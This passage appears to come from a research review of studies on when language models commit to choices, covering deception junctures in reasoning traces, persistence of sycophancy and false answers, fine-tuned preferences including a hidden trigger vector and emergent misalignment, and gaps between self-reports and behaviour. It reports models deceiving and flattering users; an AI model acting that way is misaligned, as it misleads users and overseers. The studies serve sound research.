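Because the researchers knew the cards, the maze and the defects, they could label replies without asking people to judge them. They sampled several replies to each situation. If these included both honest and deceptive ones, they kept one of each, and otherwise they discarded the situation. They then fixed the reasoning up to the end of a sentence k, generated 50 continuations, and took the share that ended in deception as the deception rate p̂(k). The change made by one sentence is

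Δ_k = p̂(k) − p̂(k−1)

A sentence is a deceptive commitment juncture if its Δ_k is above 0.3, and an honest one if its Δ_k is below −0.3. The standard error of a difference between two such rates is at most about 0.1, so the threshold is roughly three standard errors.

Measuring every sentence would have taken too much computation. For a deceptive trace (the written reasoning behind a deceptive outcome), the researchers first searched for the point where the rate passed 50%, then took more measurements where it rose most. This gave 14 or 15 measurements per trace, while the average trace had 43 to 70 sentences, depending on the model. The table shows the share of traces with a juncture and how far through the reasoning the first one came on average.

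| Model | Deceptive traces with a juncture | Average position | Honest traces with a juncture | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen 7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 21.2% | 67.0% |
| R1-Distill Llama 8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% | 66.8% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% | 52.5% |

Sudden turns towards deception usually came after the middle of the reasoning, but between 42% and 84% of deceptive traces had no such turn. In some of these, deception may have been likely from the first sentence. In others, the rate of deception may have climbed in steps smaller than 0.3. Only the first pattern would suggest that the prompt had largely settled the outcome, and the share of traces with a sudden turn does not distinguish between the two.

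The share also varied widely by situation, from 2.0% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in Offer Negotiation to 81.8% for the 7-billion-parameter one in Maze Guide. The maze figure is the hardest to interpret because a guide that misreads the map also leaves the shortest path. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that this label mixes poor route-finding with deception, so some of these junctures may be points where a small model settled on a wrong route.

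### What the selection of situations hides

Merrill and Srivastava discarded situations that produced only honest or only deceptive replies, which removed many of the cases in which the prompt had made one outcome nearly certain. Suppose they sampled ten replies to each situation. Both kinds of reply would almost always appear if the chance of deception were 50%, but only 18% of the time if it were 98% (1 − 0.98^10 − 0.02^10), so about four in five situations with a 98% chance would be discarded.

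Even the remaining situations do not supply honest and deceptive replies in the proportions the models normally produce. A situation that leads to deception 98% of the time still supplies one honest trace and one deceptive trace. This design suits the study's purpose of finding the sentences at which outcomes diverge. But the study cannot show how often a prompt determines the outcome, and its percentages do not describe a typical reply from these models.

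The decoding settings, which also affect the rates, are unclear. Merrill and Srivastava give the temperature as 0.7 in their main text, but write in an appendix that they used 0.5 throughout.

### Whether the turning points mean anything

Human readers could often recognise the juncture in the text. Merrill and Srivastava showed crowd workers excerpts from 100 deceptive traces, ending just before or just after the juncture. By majority vote, the workers predicted deception for 26.1% of the shorter excerpts and 78.7% of the longer ones. In a second task, they marked the earliest sentence at which the decision became clear. In about a third of responses, workers said that no sentence made it clear, but when they did pick one, the majority choice nearly always matched the sentence found by resampling.

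The models' internal states also helped identify junctures. Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers on four environments and tested them on the fifth, using the model's state at the end of each sentence. Classifiers based on the words did little better than chance, with AUCs of at most 0.544, while those that combined attention patterns with activations reached 0.70 to 0.76. However, the input included the juncture sentence, so the classifiers recognised a juncture the model had just written rather than forecasting one from the end of the prompt.

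The researchers also intervened at the turning points. They selected between 0.8% and 8.3% of each model's attention heads, using only the Bluff environment, and replaced those heads' activations during the deceptive sentence with activations from an honest continuation. This lowered the average probability of the sentence's tokens by 31% to 77% in the other four environments. However, a model can still deceive in other words when one sentence becomes less likely. When the researchers instead steered R1-Distill Qwen 7B for the first 50 tokens after the prefix and then let it continue normally, the deception rate fell only from 63.0% to 51.9%.

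Because these interventions came partway through the reply, they show only that the outcome could still change at that stage.

### Stopping the model to ask for its choice

Resampling shows how a reply will probably end if the model keeps writing. Another method, which takes less compute, is to interrupt the reasoning, add a phrase that calls for an answer, and record the probability of each option. This shows what the model would answer if it had to stop there, which can differ widely from the answer it would reach with its full reasoning, as in the multiplication of 347 by 26.

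*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used forced answers to study GPT-OSS 20B in a small grid world. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, choosing left, right, up or down at each step. It could see the whole grid and reasoned before every move. The researchers interrupted 1,276 decisions at up to 80 points each.

Before the model wrote any reasoning, the move it finally made had an average probability of 0.34, compared with 0.25 if all four moves had been equally likely. This starting probability was 0.66 when the final move was to the right, but 0.14, below chance, when it was up or down. A general habit of favouring the right could produce much of this pattern, so even the small average advantage over chance may have little to do with the particular position.

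The average probability of the final move rose to 0.92 in the last quarter of the reasoning. Okcu and colleagues define commitment as the point after which the preferred move never changes again. Half of the decisions reached it by 49% of the way through, after an average of six changes of preference. Most decisions reached it only after the reasoning had first mentioned a move as a candidate, while 37.0% reached it earlier. In the 753 decisions with a clear written conclusion, commitment came a median of 523 tokens before that conclusion.

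This definition sets no minimum probability, and researchers can apply it only to a complete trace. A preference may still have been insecure after its last change. Even when the final move had a probability above 0.9, the preference changed again later in 8.9% of cases.

In two further experiments, Okcu and colleagues took the prompt from one decision and added part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. When forced to answer, the model gave the other decision's move an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally chosen for that prompt 0.13 to 0.17. The written reasoning therefore strongly influenced the choice, though some of this effect may have arisen because the transplanted reasoning also described the other grid.

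In the other experiment, they added a single sentence stating that the second most likely move was correct. When the model's eventual move had a probability below 0.7, the added sentence always switched the forced choice to the suggested move. When the probability was at least 0.95, it did so in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. A strong preference therefore made a switch less likely, but one sentence could still often reverse it.

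Changing the activations had much less effect. Steering the last 12 tokens of the reasoning towards a chosen move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than steering in a random direction. Replacing those tokens' activations with ones from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. Since the network still had access to all the earlier reasoning, these results do not show that the activations were irrelevant.

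### Commitment before the stated answer

Zhang and Chen's team used a similar measure for yes/no questions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for example, whether the sum of four numbers was even. The model had to fill in a five-line template with the working and put its verdict on the last line. At each token before the verdict, the researchers calculated how likely the model was to continue directly with each answer. Their measure is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

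δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

The model counts as committed from the first token at which δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2, provided the favoured answer does not change again before the verdict. A margin of 2 gives the favoured answer a probability of about 88% when only the two answers are counted. The lead is the number of tokens from the point of commitment to the first token at which a program can read the verdict.

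In three versions of the sum task, with different wording or answer words, the average lead was 17 to 20 tokens. When the question was whether one sum was larger than another, the average lead was 31 tokens, in replies that reached the verdict after about 37. The model therefore usually favoured its final answer almost from the start of these replies. Its accuracy was 84%, and eight wrong answers also met the definition of commitment, so the measure tracks what the model will answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

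The template accounts for part of the lead. In the standard sum task, the third line contains the total and the fourth states whether it is even or odd, which reveals the verdict, but the program checks only the fifth. Some of the 17 tokens therefore come after the model has in effect written its answer. The leads in this version were also skewed, with an average of 17 tokens but a median of 10. In a stricter replication, designed so that the program could read every answer, the lead was shorter but still positive.

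Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding, so they tracked these probabilities instead of regenerating replies. The probabilities do not measure how often sampled continuations would end in "yes". They also tried to change δ by steering activations, but the shifts were small and none of the final answers they could read changed. They found positive leads in three other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, so the effect is not unique to Qwen3.

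The answer was settled 17 tokens before the model stated it in one case, and halfway through a long chain of reasoning in another. Both points come after the model started writing. Of these tasks, comparing two sums came closest to having its answer settled before writing began, and it needs little calculation.

### When the reply becomes the prompt

In a conversation, the model's first reply becomes part of the prompt for its second, so the outcome of sampling in the first turn is fixed by the second. Suppose a model is equally likely to take the gamble or the sure sum the first time, and then repeats its earlier choice 90% of the time. Its second choice is fairly predictable from the second prompt, which includes the first choice, but is an even chance at the start of the conversation. Differences between second prompts account for 64% of the variance in the second choice, and sampling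 from those prompts accounts for the rest. The opening prompt accounts for none of the variance.

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured this kind of persistence for three behaviours: refusing a request, sycophancy and giving false answers. They ran 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and noted whether each reply showed the behaviour. They then calculated the probability that a reply with the behaviour was followed by another with it, and the probability that a reply without it was followed by another without it. They added the two probabilities, which sum to 1 if earlier replies make no difference.

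The sum averaged 1.31. The amount above 1 is the difference between the chance of the behaviour after a reply that showed it and the chance after one that did not. On one set of harmful requests, the models refused 89% of the time after a refusal and 30% after complying, for a sum of 1.59. On a set of trivia questions, they gave a false answer 44% of the time after a false answer and 32% after a correct one, for a sum of 1.12. Simhi and colleagues report broadly similar patterns for two closed models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

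They also compared the open models' activations at the first token of each answer, measuring the angle between the average for replies with the behaviour and the average for replies without it. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusals and 6 to 14 degrees for false answers. Across models and datasets, behaviours with larger angles tended to persist more, with a rank correlation of 0.78.

However, the researchers had ordered the questions so that each was similar in meaning to the one before, and this alone could produce persistence. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests on half of the topics and 10% on the other half, and ignores the earlier conversation. If neighbouring requests always come from the same half, a refusal will follow a refusal 82% of the time, and compliance will follow compliance equally often. These two rates add up to 1.64, which is higher than any of the averages Simhi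 and colleagues report.

Shuffling the questions weakened the effect. The paper interprets this as a sign that persistence depends on a coherent conversation, but similarity between neighbouring questions would give the same result. A clearer test would keep the questions fixed and change only the model's earlier replies, for example by inserting a refusal in one copy of the conversation and an answer in the other.

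A model's later replies can draw on its earlier ones through the same attention mechanism that carries information from the user's message. A probe at the end of the user's tenth message therefore reads a state that reflects nine earlier replies as well as the user's words. If the probe predicts that the model will recommend the gamble, that prediction may reflect a lasting preference from training or a phrase that sampling happened to produce in the first reply.

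## Fine-tuning studies: where training places a new preference

A model's preference for gambles could come from any stage of its training, or from a phrase it wrote earlier in the conversation. Researchers remove this uncertainty by fine-tuning a preference into one copy of the model and giving the same prompts to that copy and an unchanged one. Any systematic difference in behaviour then comes from the fine-tuning, and researchers can examine at which layers and tokens the trained change takes effect.

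### A preference as one added vector

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train copies of Gemma 3 12B to always take the risky option or always take the safe one. The training examples never labelled an option as risky, but the trained models could still identify themselves as risky or safe, as Betley and colleagues had found earlier. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the model applies what it learned in fine-tuning to questions unlike its training data.

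The adapters changed only the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time. Adapting a single block at around layer 22 worked as well as adapting the blocks in every layer. To see what the adapter had learned, the researchers compared the block's output with and without it at 40 token positions, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The adapter had rank 64, so it could have changed the output in up to 64 independent directions, but the differences almost all lay along one line, with cosine similarities close to 1 in absolute value.

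At each position the adapter adds c · v, where v is a fixed direction and the number c depends on the activations there, so the adapter is not quite a constant vector. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, likewise describes a rank-1 LoRA adapter as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether a fixed weight would be enough. They trained a single vector from scratch, with no adapter, and it did at least as well as the adapters at making the model identify itself as risky or safe.

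Wang and colleagues also extracted a vector from the adapter of a safety-trained model and multiplied it by the output matrix to see which tokens it promoted. The top ten included "cautious", "lowering", words for "reduce" in several languages, and "clarinet". They suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as caution, and that fine-tuning learns a direction that moves the activations towards them.

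### The same vector in the prompt and the reply

Suppose training has the effect of adding v at every position i:

h'_i = h_i + v

Fine-tuning changes the keys and values that the network stores for the prompt. During the reply, it also changes each new token's queries, keys and values, and the activations from which the network computes the next token's probabilities. A preference of this kind therefore acts both while the network processes the prompt and while it writes the reply.

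The next attention layer shows how the two contributions combine. If we ignore normalisation and write W_V for the matrix that turns activations into values, adding v to a position changes its value vector by W_V v. Let a be the share of attention that a token in the reply gives to the prompt, and hold the attention weights fixed. The attention output then changes by:

- a · W_V v if only the prompt positions receive v
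- (1 − a) · W_V v if only the reply positions receive it
- W_V v if all positions receive it.

At the start of a reply, a might be 0.95, so the prompt supplies nearly all of this shift. If a falls to 0.4 after several paragraphs, the reply supplies most of the shift. The reply positions also receive v directly, without going through attention.

Adding v can also alter the attention weights, since it changes the query vector that a position compares with earlier tokens. Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make the model choose the risky option only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. They added the same vector to the last token before the answer whether or not the trigger was present, yet the model followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. When they restored that token's original query vectors at every layer, the trigger stopped working. They suggest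 that the added vector makes the last token attend to the trigger, whose value vectors push the model towards the risky option. The model did not learn to report that it had a trigger, and neither did models trained with LoRA adapters.

In the simpler risk task, too, they added the trained vector only to the last token before the answer. Because the answer was a single token, this result, like Gilg and colleagues' forced choices, does not show whether the vector would still control a recommendation at the end of a long reply.

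### Separate directions for separate habits

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reduced the adapter to rank 1 on one layer. They trained Gemma-2-9B to make risky economic choices, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B to write insecure code, and Gemma-2-27B to play a game in which it must get the other player to say a secret word, either "ring" or "spring". The table shows the share of answers that counted as self-aware, such as "risk" when the model was asked to choose, in one word, between risk and safety.

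| Intervention | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Rank-32 adapter, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Main direction of the adapter's changes, used for steering | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Steering vector trained from scratch | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A rank-1 adapter can only push its layer's output along one line, so the single direction is built into the method here, whereas Wang and colleagues had to discover theirs. The new findings are that such a small adapter is enough and that a fixed vector works nearly as well. Bozoukov and colleagues write that the vector recovers nearly all of the fine-tuning's behavioural effect, but their scores measure the models' descriptions of themselves, not whether the models choose the gamble or write the insecure code. A vector that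 only made the word "risk" more likely would also score well on some of the questions.

Bozoukov and colleagues trained separate copies of the Qwen model on risk and insecure code and compared the resulting vectors, whose cosine similarities ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. Low similarity is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, though, because Wang and colleagues found that retraining on the same task with a different random seed also produced quite different vectors. Removing the insecure-code component from the risk vectors left the risk scores at 0.92 or above, but this was almost bound to happen, because when two vectors have a cosine of −0.27, removing the component of one that lies along the other leaves 96% of its length.

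Swapping the vectors is a better test. Risk vectors produced self-aware answers about insecure code only 18% to 22% of the time, and insecure-code vectors produced self-aware answers about risk 10% or 11% of the time. This suggests that each vector carries information about a particular habit rather than a general ability to describe oneself. A finding about where one trained preference acts may therefore not apply to another.

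### Fifty models that prefer a word

Jiang and colleagues first built what they call the value axis, a direction in a model's activations that indicates whether the model's current approach is working. They then checked whether preference training changed the model's activations along this axis.

They built the axis from 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's turns in the style of Qwen3-8B, so the researchers could decide when the player would discover the rule. They ran the conversations through Qwen3-8B and took the first paragraph after the discovery. If the dash was the token that satisfied the rule, they averaged the activations after the dash and subtracted the average before it:

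v = average over conversations of (mean h after the rule-satisfying token − mean h before it)

The tokens after the dash always come later in the paragraph than those before it, so the axis could partly reflect position. The axis separated the two groups well for 25 new rules, with an AUC above 0.95, but the tokens came in the same order there. The tests outside the game are more convincing. Projections onto the axis were usually higher for correct code than for versions with errors. On competition maths problems, steering towards high value made the model less likely to backtrack, and steering towards low value made it more likely.

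Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 copies of Qwen3-8B, each to prefer one item, such as "bolt cutter", from a list of four or five. They trained a separate rank-16 LoRA adapter for each copy using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. On 160 test prompts with new alternatives, the copies picked their own item 27% of the time on average before training and 88% after.

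To see whether training had affected the value axis, the researchers placed each option in the model's reply in turn and measured the projection at that word. The preferred word had the highest projection in 21% of trials before training, roughly chance level, and in 36.2% afterwards. The rate rose for 44 of the 50 words. In ten models trained to avoid a word, that word had the lowest projection in 21.9% of trials before training and 27.3% afterwards.

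This effect is real but much smaller than the change in behaviour. If both figures describe the same prompts, in at least 52% of trials (88 minus 36) a model would pick its preferred word even though another option had the highest projection. The measurement also comes from a word already in the reply, so it cannot show what led the model to pick that word. Jiang and colleagues interpret the effect as greater confidence after the choice.

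That confidence can affect what the model writes next. When the researchers asked 20 of the models to use their preferred word in the names of functions and variables, the models wrote shorter code with fewer comments, much as they did when steered towards high value. Other words did not have this effect, and words the models avoided had the opposite effect. Part of what training changed may therefore matter only once the word has appeared in the text.

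The value axis showed almost no sign of the new preference in the prompt. Across ten of the models, the preferred word had the highest projection in the user's list in 19.3% of trials before training and 20.2% afterwards. In the reply, this rose from 24.1% to 35.9%. Adding the value axis to an option in the user's message also did not make the model pick that option more often. The model picked it most often, about 38% of the time, with almost no steering, and less often when steered in either direction.

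### Why steering the prompt worked in one study and not the other

The null result seems to contradict Gilg and colleagues, who could almost completely control Gemma-3-27B's choices by adding their preference vector to task tokens in the prompt. If prompt tokens carry a task's value in one model, we might expect them to carry a word's value in another.

A second direction from Jiang and colleagues' study removes much of the contradiction. They compared the paragraph in which the player first satisfies the rule, before any approval from the user, with the next paragraph, written after the user's first +1. They call this difference the boundary axis and interpret it as a general measure of how good something is, or how likely it is to earn approval. After preference training, the boundary axis ranked the preferred word highest more often in both the prompt and the reply. Adding the axis to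 an option in the user's message raised how often the model picked that option from 37.7% to 44.1%.

The trained preference was therefore readable in the prompt, but not along the value axis. This makes sense if that axis tracks the model's confidence in its own course of action, because the model has not yet taken one when it processes the user's list. Researchers who tested only the value axis could easily have concluded that the preference was absent until the model started writing.

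Even so, a gain of six points is far from the near-total control in Gemma. Some of the gap probably exists because Jiang and colleagues only raised one option in a list. Gilg and colleagues also had little effect when they raised one harmless task without lowering the other.

The directions also come from different kinds of data. Gilg and colleagues fitted theirs to the model's own choices among thousands of tasks, so it probably captured whatever those choices depended on. The boundary axis comes from approval in a guessing game, and may overlap only partly with whatever makes a model pick "accordion" over "broccoli". The model may not evaluate such words at all, because Jiang and colleagues asked it to select the item that "stands out to you the most", and it could do that by picking an unusual or prominent word. A task gives the model more to evaluate, such as whether the request is harmful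 or tedious, and gives the researchers many more tokens to steer.

The model and the layer may matter too. Gilg and colleagues' steering failed in Qwen-3.5-122B, and in Gemma it worked mainly in the first half of the network. Jiang and colleagues took the boundary and value axes from layers 19 and 21 of the 36 in Qwen3-8B. If the relevant information from the options has already reached the later tokens by those layers, changing the options there would have little effect.

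Jiang and colleagues steered the original Qwen3-8B, not the copies with the trained preferences, so any difference between newly trained and existing preferences cannot explain the steering results. Both studies therefore tested whether prompt tokens influence choices the model was already disposed to make, not whether changing the prompt's representation could remove or reverse a newly trained preference.

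### Steering only the prompt

Several studies have applied a vector only to the prompt, mostly to control models without damaging their other abilities. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained vectors that bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into a model's replies. One kind acted on every token of the prompt and reply, and the other acted on only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt. They scored the replies from 0 to 2 for a combination of fluency, relevance and use of the concept. With the same training objective, the prompt-only vectors scored slightly higher in Gemma 2 2B (0.76 against 0.74) and 9B (0.86 against 0.82), and clearly higher in Qwen2.5-32B (1.05 against 0.92).

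A change to four prompt tokens can therefore influence a whole reply. But on maths questions with prompts of around a thousand tokens, the prompt-only vectors did worse than the full-sequence vectors in both Gemma models (0.36 against 0.66 in the smaller one), though they still did better in the Qwen model. We would expect the Gemma results if four tokens received a smaller share of the attention in a long prompt.

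Bao and colleagues also found that the two kinds of vector had different best directions, and that a full-sequence vector could not simply be moved to the prompt. So if someone extracts a vector from an ordinary adapter, applies it to the prompt alone and finds that the preference disappears, the prompt may still be able to carry that preference along a different direction, which the adapter's training was not optimised to find.

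Strength can be misleading in the same way. *One Token Can Be Enough* shows that if steering does not alter the attention weights, a vector at one position can match weaker steering at many. The required strength is

β = λ × (total attention to all the steered positions) / (attention to the one position)

where λ is the strength at each of the many positions. If those positions receive 60% of the attention and the last prompt token receives 6%, the vector at that token has to be ten times as strong. In practice, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used strengths of up to 50 on the last prompt token of a Gemma model, but only up to 5 when steering all of its prompt tokens. Comparing the two phases at the same strength could therefore make the prompt look less important than it is.

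*One Token Can Be Enough* also tested steering at the last prompt token alone in Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. This often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, even on how a model formatted its final answer after working through a maths problem. The study does not establish whether the effect persists in the stored activations or whether steering changes the first few words, which then influence the rest.

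### Swapping the prompt's cache between models

These vectors control concepts and formats, and researchers designed them for the positions where they act. Finding out where ordinary fine-tuning puts a disposition requires keeping the trained adapter unchanged and switching it on for only one phase, either before the model starts writing or while it writes. Loos and Eberle (2026) did this in *KV-Cache Patching* with Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained LoRA adapters for 12 tasks and swapped the KV cache between each fine-tuned model and its original.

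When the original model writes a reply using the fine-tuned model's stored prompt, the training affects only prompt processing. When the fine-tuned model writes using the original's stored prompt, the training affects only decoding. Loos and Eberle generated 20 replies to each of 43 to 150 prompts per task and sorted the tasks into three groups:

- Conventions, such as always answering in German, writing in lower case or refusing harmless requests, mostly transferred to the original model with the prompt's cache. The fine-tuned model mostly lost them when it used the original's cache.
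- Dispositions, such as sycophancy and harmful behaviour, also transferred to a substantial degree, though sycophancy often required the fine-tuned model's cache for the reply as well as the prompt.
- Capabilities, such as extracting records or converting Georgian spelling to pronunciation, mostly did not transfer. They depended on the fine-tuned weights during decoding.

The harmful behaviour came from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. The Qwen2.5 model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, while the original model never did. When the original used the fine-tuned model's cache for both prompt and reply, it gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time. Most of the effect transferred, but the behaviour was rare even in the fine-tuned model.

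Loos and Eberle also extended the swap one token at a time and measured how far the next-token predictions moved from one model's to the other's. Most of the change occurred at a few positions. For several behaviours, including answering in German and two kinds of misalignment, much of the shift came from the system prompt and the markers around it, before the user's message. Most of the user's message added little. The markers at the end of the message, especially the last token of the prompt, shifted the predictions further, and by a large amount for the dispositions.

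The early shift is informative because no position can draw on later ones. The stored entries for the system prompt are the same whatever the user asks next, so they can contain only a general tendency, much like a hidden instruction to answer in German, and not a decision about the question. Entries at the last token could contain something specific to the question. Loos and Eberle point out that the important positions hold tokens that were identical in every training example, which may have made it easier for training to store a behaviour there.

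This is the best evidence so far that fine-tuning can place a disposition in the activations a model computes while reading the prompt. It shows that those activations causally affect what the model writes, but not that the computation is finished before the model starts writing, since the original model still has to compose the German sentences.

The location also depends on how the training was done, so the same behaviour might sit in different places in two models. Loos and Eberle used a low learning rate in their main experiments. With higher rates, or when they trained all the weights, the fine-tuned models relied less on their own cache, and conventions tended to survive in either phase. Work on serving models more cheaply shows that training can also be confined to the reply. *Activated LoRA* (2025) describes adapters that leave the prompt's stored entries unchanged and act only on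 tokens after a chosen point. In *PrefillShare* (2026), accuracy fell and eventually collapsed as fine-tuned models reused more of the original model's cache, but training the decoding weights on that cache from the start avoided this problem.

No published experiment seems to have made this swap for a trained preference between options, such as the gamble over the sure £50. Loos and Eberle's closest task is training on risky financial advice, but they measured general misalignment rather than how often the model recommended a risk. The swap would require the model to discuss the options before choosing, because the prompt almost inevitably determines a one-letter answer.

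Suppose the original model recommends the gamble in 20% of such replies and the fine-tuned model in 90%. If the original model recommends it 85% of the time with the fine-tuned model's prompt cache, the fine-tuned model's representation of the prompt is enough to produce the preference. If the original model stays near 20%, and the fine-tuned model still reaches 85% with the original's cache, the preference takes effect mainly during decoding. If both models recommend the gamble often after the swap, fine-tuning's effect on either phase is enough, and if both rarely do, the preference depends on its effect on both phases.

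## Behavioural comparisons: do models describe what they do?

Fine-tuned preferences are useful for checking self-reports, because researchers know what they trained and can keep any description of it out of the training data. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of behaviours such as making risky choices, without descriptions of those behaviours, then asked the models about them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes one question, "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?", and the answer "Risk-seeking". Bozoukov and colleagues point out that the models had never been trained to report on themselves.

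### Reporting preferences as numbers

"Risk-seeking" is a coarse answer, and a model choosing between two labels would often be right by luck. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, set a harder test. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differed on the same five attributes, and each attribute i had a random weight ω_i between −100 and +100. The decision-maker picked the option o with the higher total

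U(o) = Σ ω_i o_i

where o_i is the option's normalised value on attribute i. Suppose Macbeth's weights are +80 for natural light and −30 for floor area, and two flats are otherwise equal. A flat with values of 0.9 for light and 0.8 for area has a total of 72 − 24 = 48. It beats a flat with values of 0.4 and 0.1, which has a total of 32 − 3 = 29.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without revealing the weights. They then used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it had learned. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, they asked the models to consider similar choices and state only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The table shows how well these reports correlated with the weights estimated from the fine-tuned models' choices.

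| Reports compared with actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model fine-tuned on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

For the third row, the researchers trained the models to state the intended weights for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. This training raised the share of variance explained from 29% to 55% in GPT-4o. Some of the gain may have come from learning to use the scale, for example by giving negative weights more often.

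Common sense cannot explain the accuracy in the second row, because the weights were random and the original models' reports were almost unrelated to those weights. It could explain more of the accuracy in the last two rows, which cover 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not trained, because a model's general idea of what Jean Valjean would like, for example, could shape both its choices and its report.

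The models answered only "A" or "B", so the prompt almost inevitably determined their choices, as in Gilg and colleagues' experiments. The correlations therefore show that models can partly report preferences that take effect before the first token, but not whether they can report preferences that emerge during a long reply.

### Questionnaires that do not predict behaviour

Self-reports match behaviour much less well when researchers ask about broad traits and test behaviour they did not train into the model. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models, from Qwen2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, questionnaires on self-regulation and the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness and extraversion. They then tested the models' risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the associations between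 traits and behaviours were statistically significant, and 52% of those had the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Prompting the models to be agreeable raised their self-reported agreeableness but had almost no effect on sycophancy.

The models' self-descriptions may still have been accurate. Han and colleagues looked for associations within each model, across different system prompts, temperatures and repeated runs. A model that always took risks and always reported taking risks would show no association, because neither measure would vary. They also based the expected direction of each association on human psychology, which may not apply to language models.

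Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared models' questionnaire answers with their replies to everyday queries. They tested eight open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, ranging from 4 to 235 billion parameters. For each of 104 real queries, they calculated the probability that a model would write each of five prepared replies. Earlier work had used ratings by 681 people to link these replies to particular values and traits. They then ranked the values and traits by the average log-probability of the matching replies.

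Two questionnaires on the same subject gave similar rankings, with average correlations of 0.74 for values and 0.77 for traits. But correlations between questionnaires and reply probabilities averaged only 0.11 to 0.31. This may be partly because it is obvious what the questionnaire items measure. When the researchers disguised the items, the models' answers to items on the same trait became less consistent.

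The replies were not the models' own, and the probability of a long text depends on its style as well as the values it expresses. However, the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for length. People's questionnaire answers did help predict which replies they identified with, so the two measures can be related.

Questionnaires designed for humans might still cover the wrong things, so Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about language models' habits, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Contreras grouped the answers into five traits and compared them with ratings of the models' replies to ordinary prompts. Three language models rated all 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

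The models' self-reports were highly consistent, but their average correlation with the human ratings was 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). The human ratings agreed much better with those of the language-model judges, at 0.51. Self-reports of caution, the trait that people rated most reliably, correlated with the human ratings at −0.14. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words. The last result fits the models' poor forecasts of reply length in Dong and colleagues' study.

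With only 25 models, the estimates for individual traits are imprecise. A correlation across models also tests whether a model can judge how cautious it is compared with others, and it has little basis for doing so. But the self-reports were also inconsistent across question formats, as direct statements and multiple-choice scenarios about the same habits ranked the models in unrelated orders.

### The same questions in one conversation and in two

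Han's and Song's teams tested whether self-reports predict behaviour in general. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked when they do. They tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, on four tasks:

- For risk-taking, the model decided how many cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones.
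- For sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, saw a conflicting opinion and answered again.
- For honesty, it stated its confidence in a factual answer, then reviewed the answer and stated its confidence again.
- For implicit bias, it matched social groups with positive or negative attributes.

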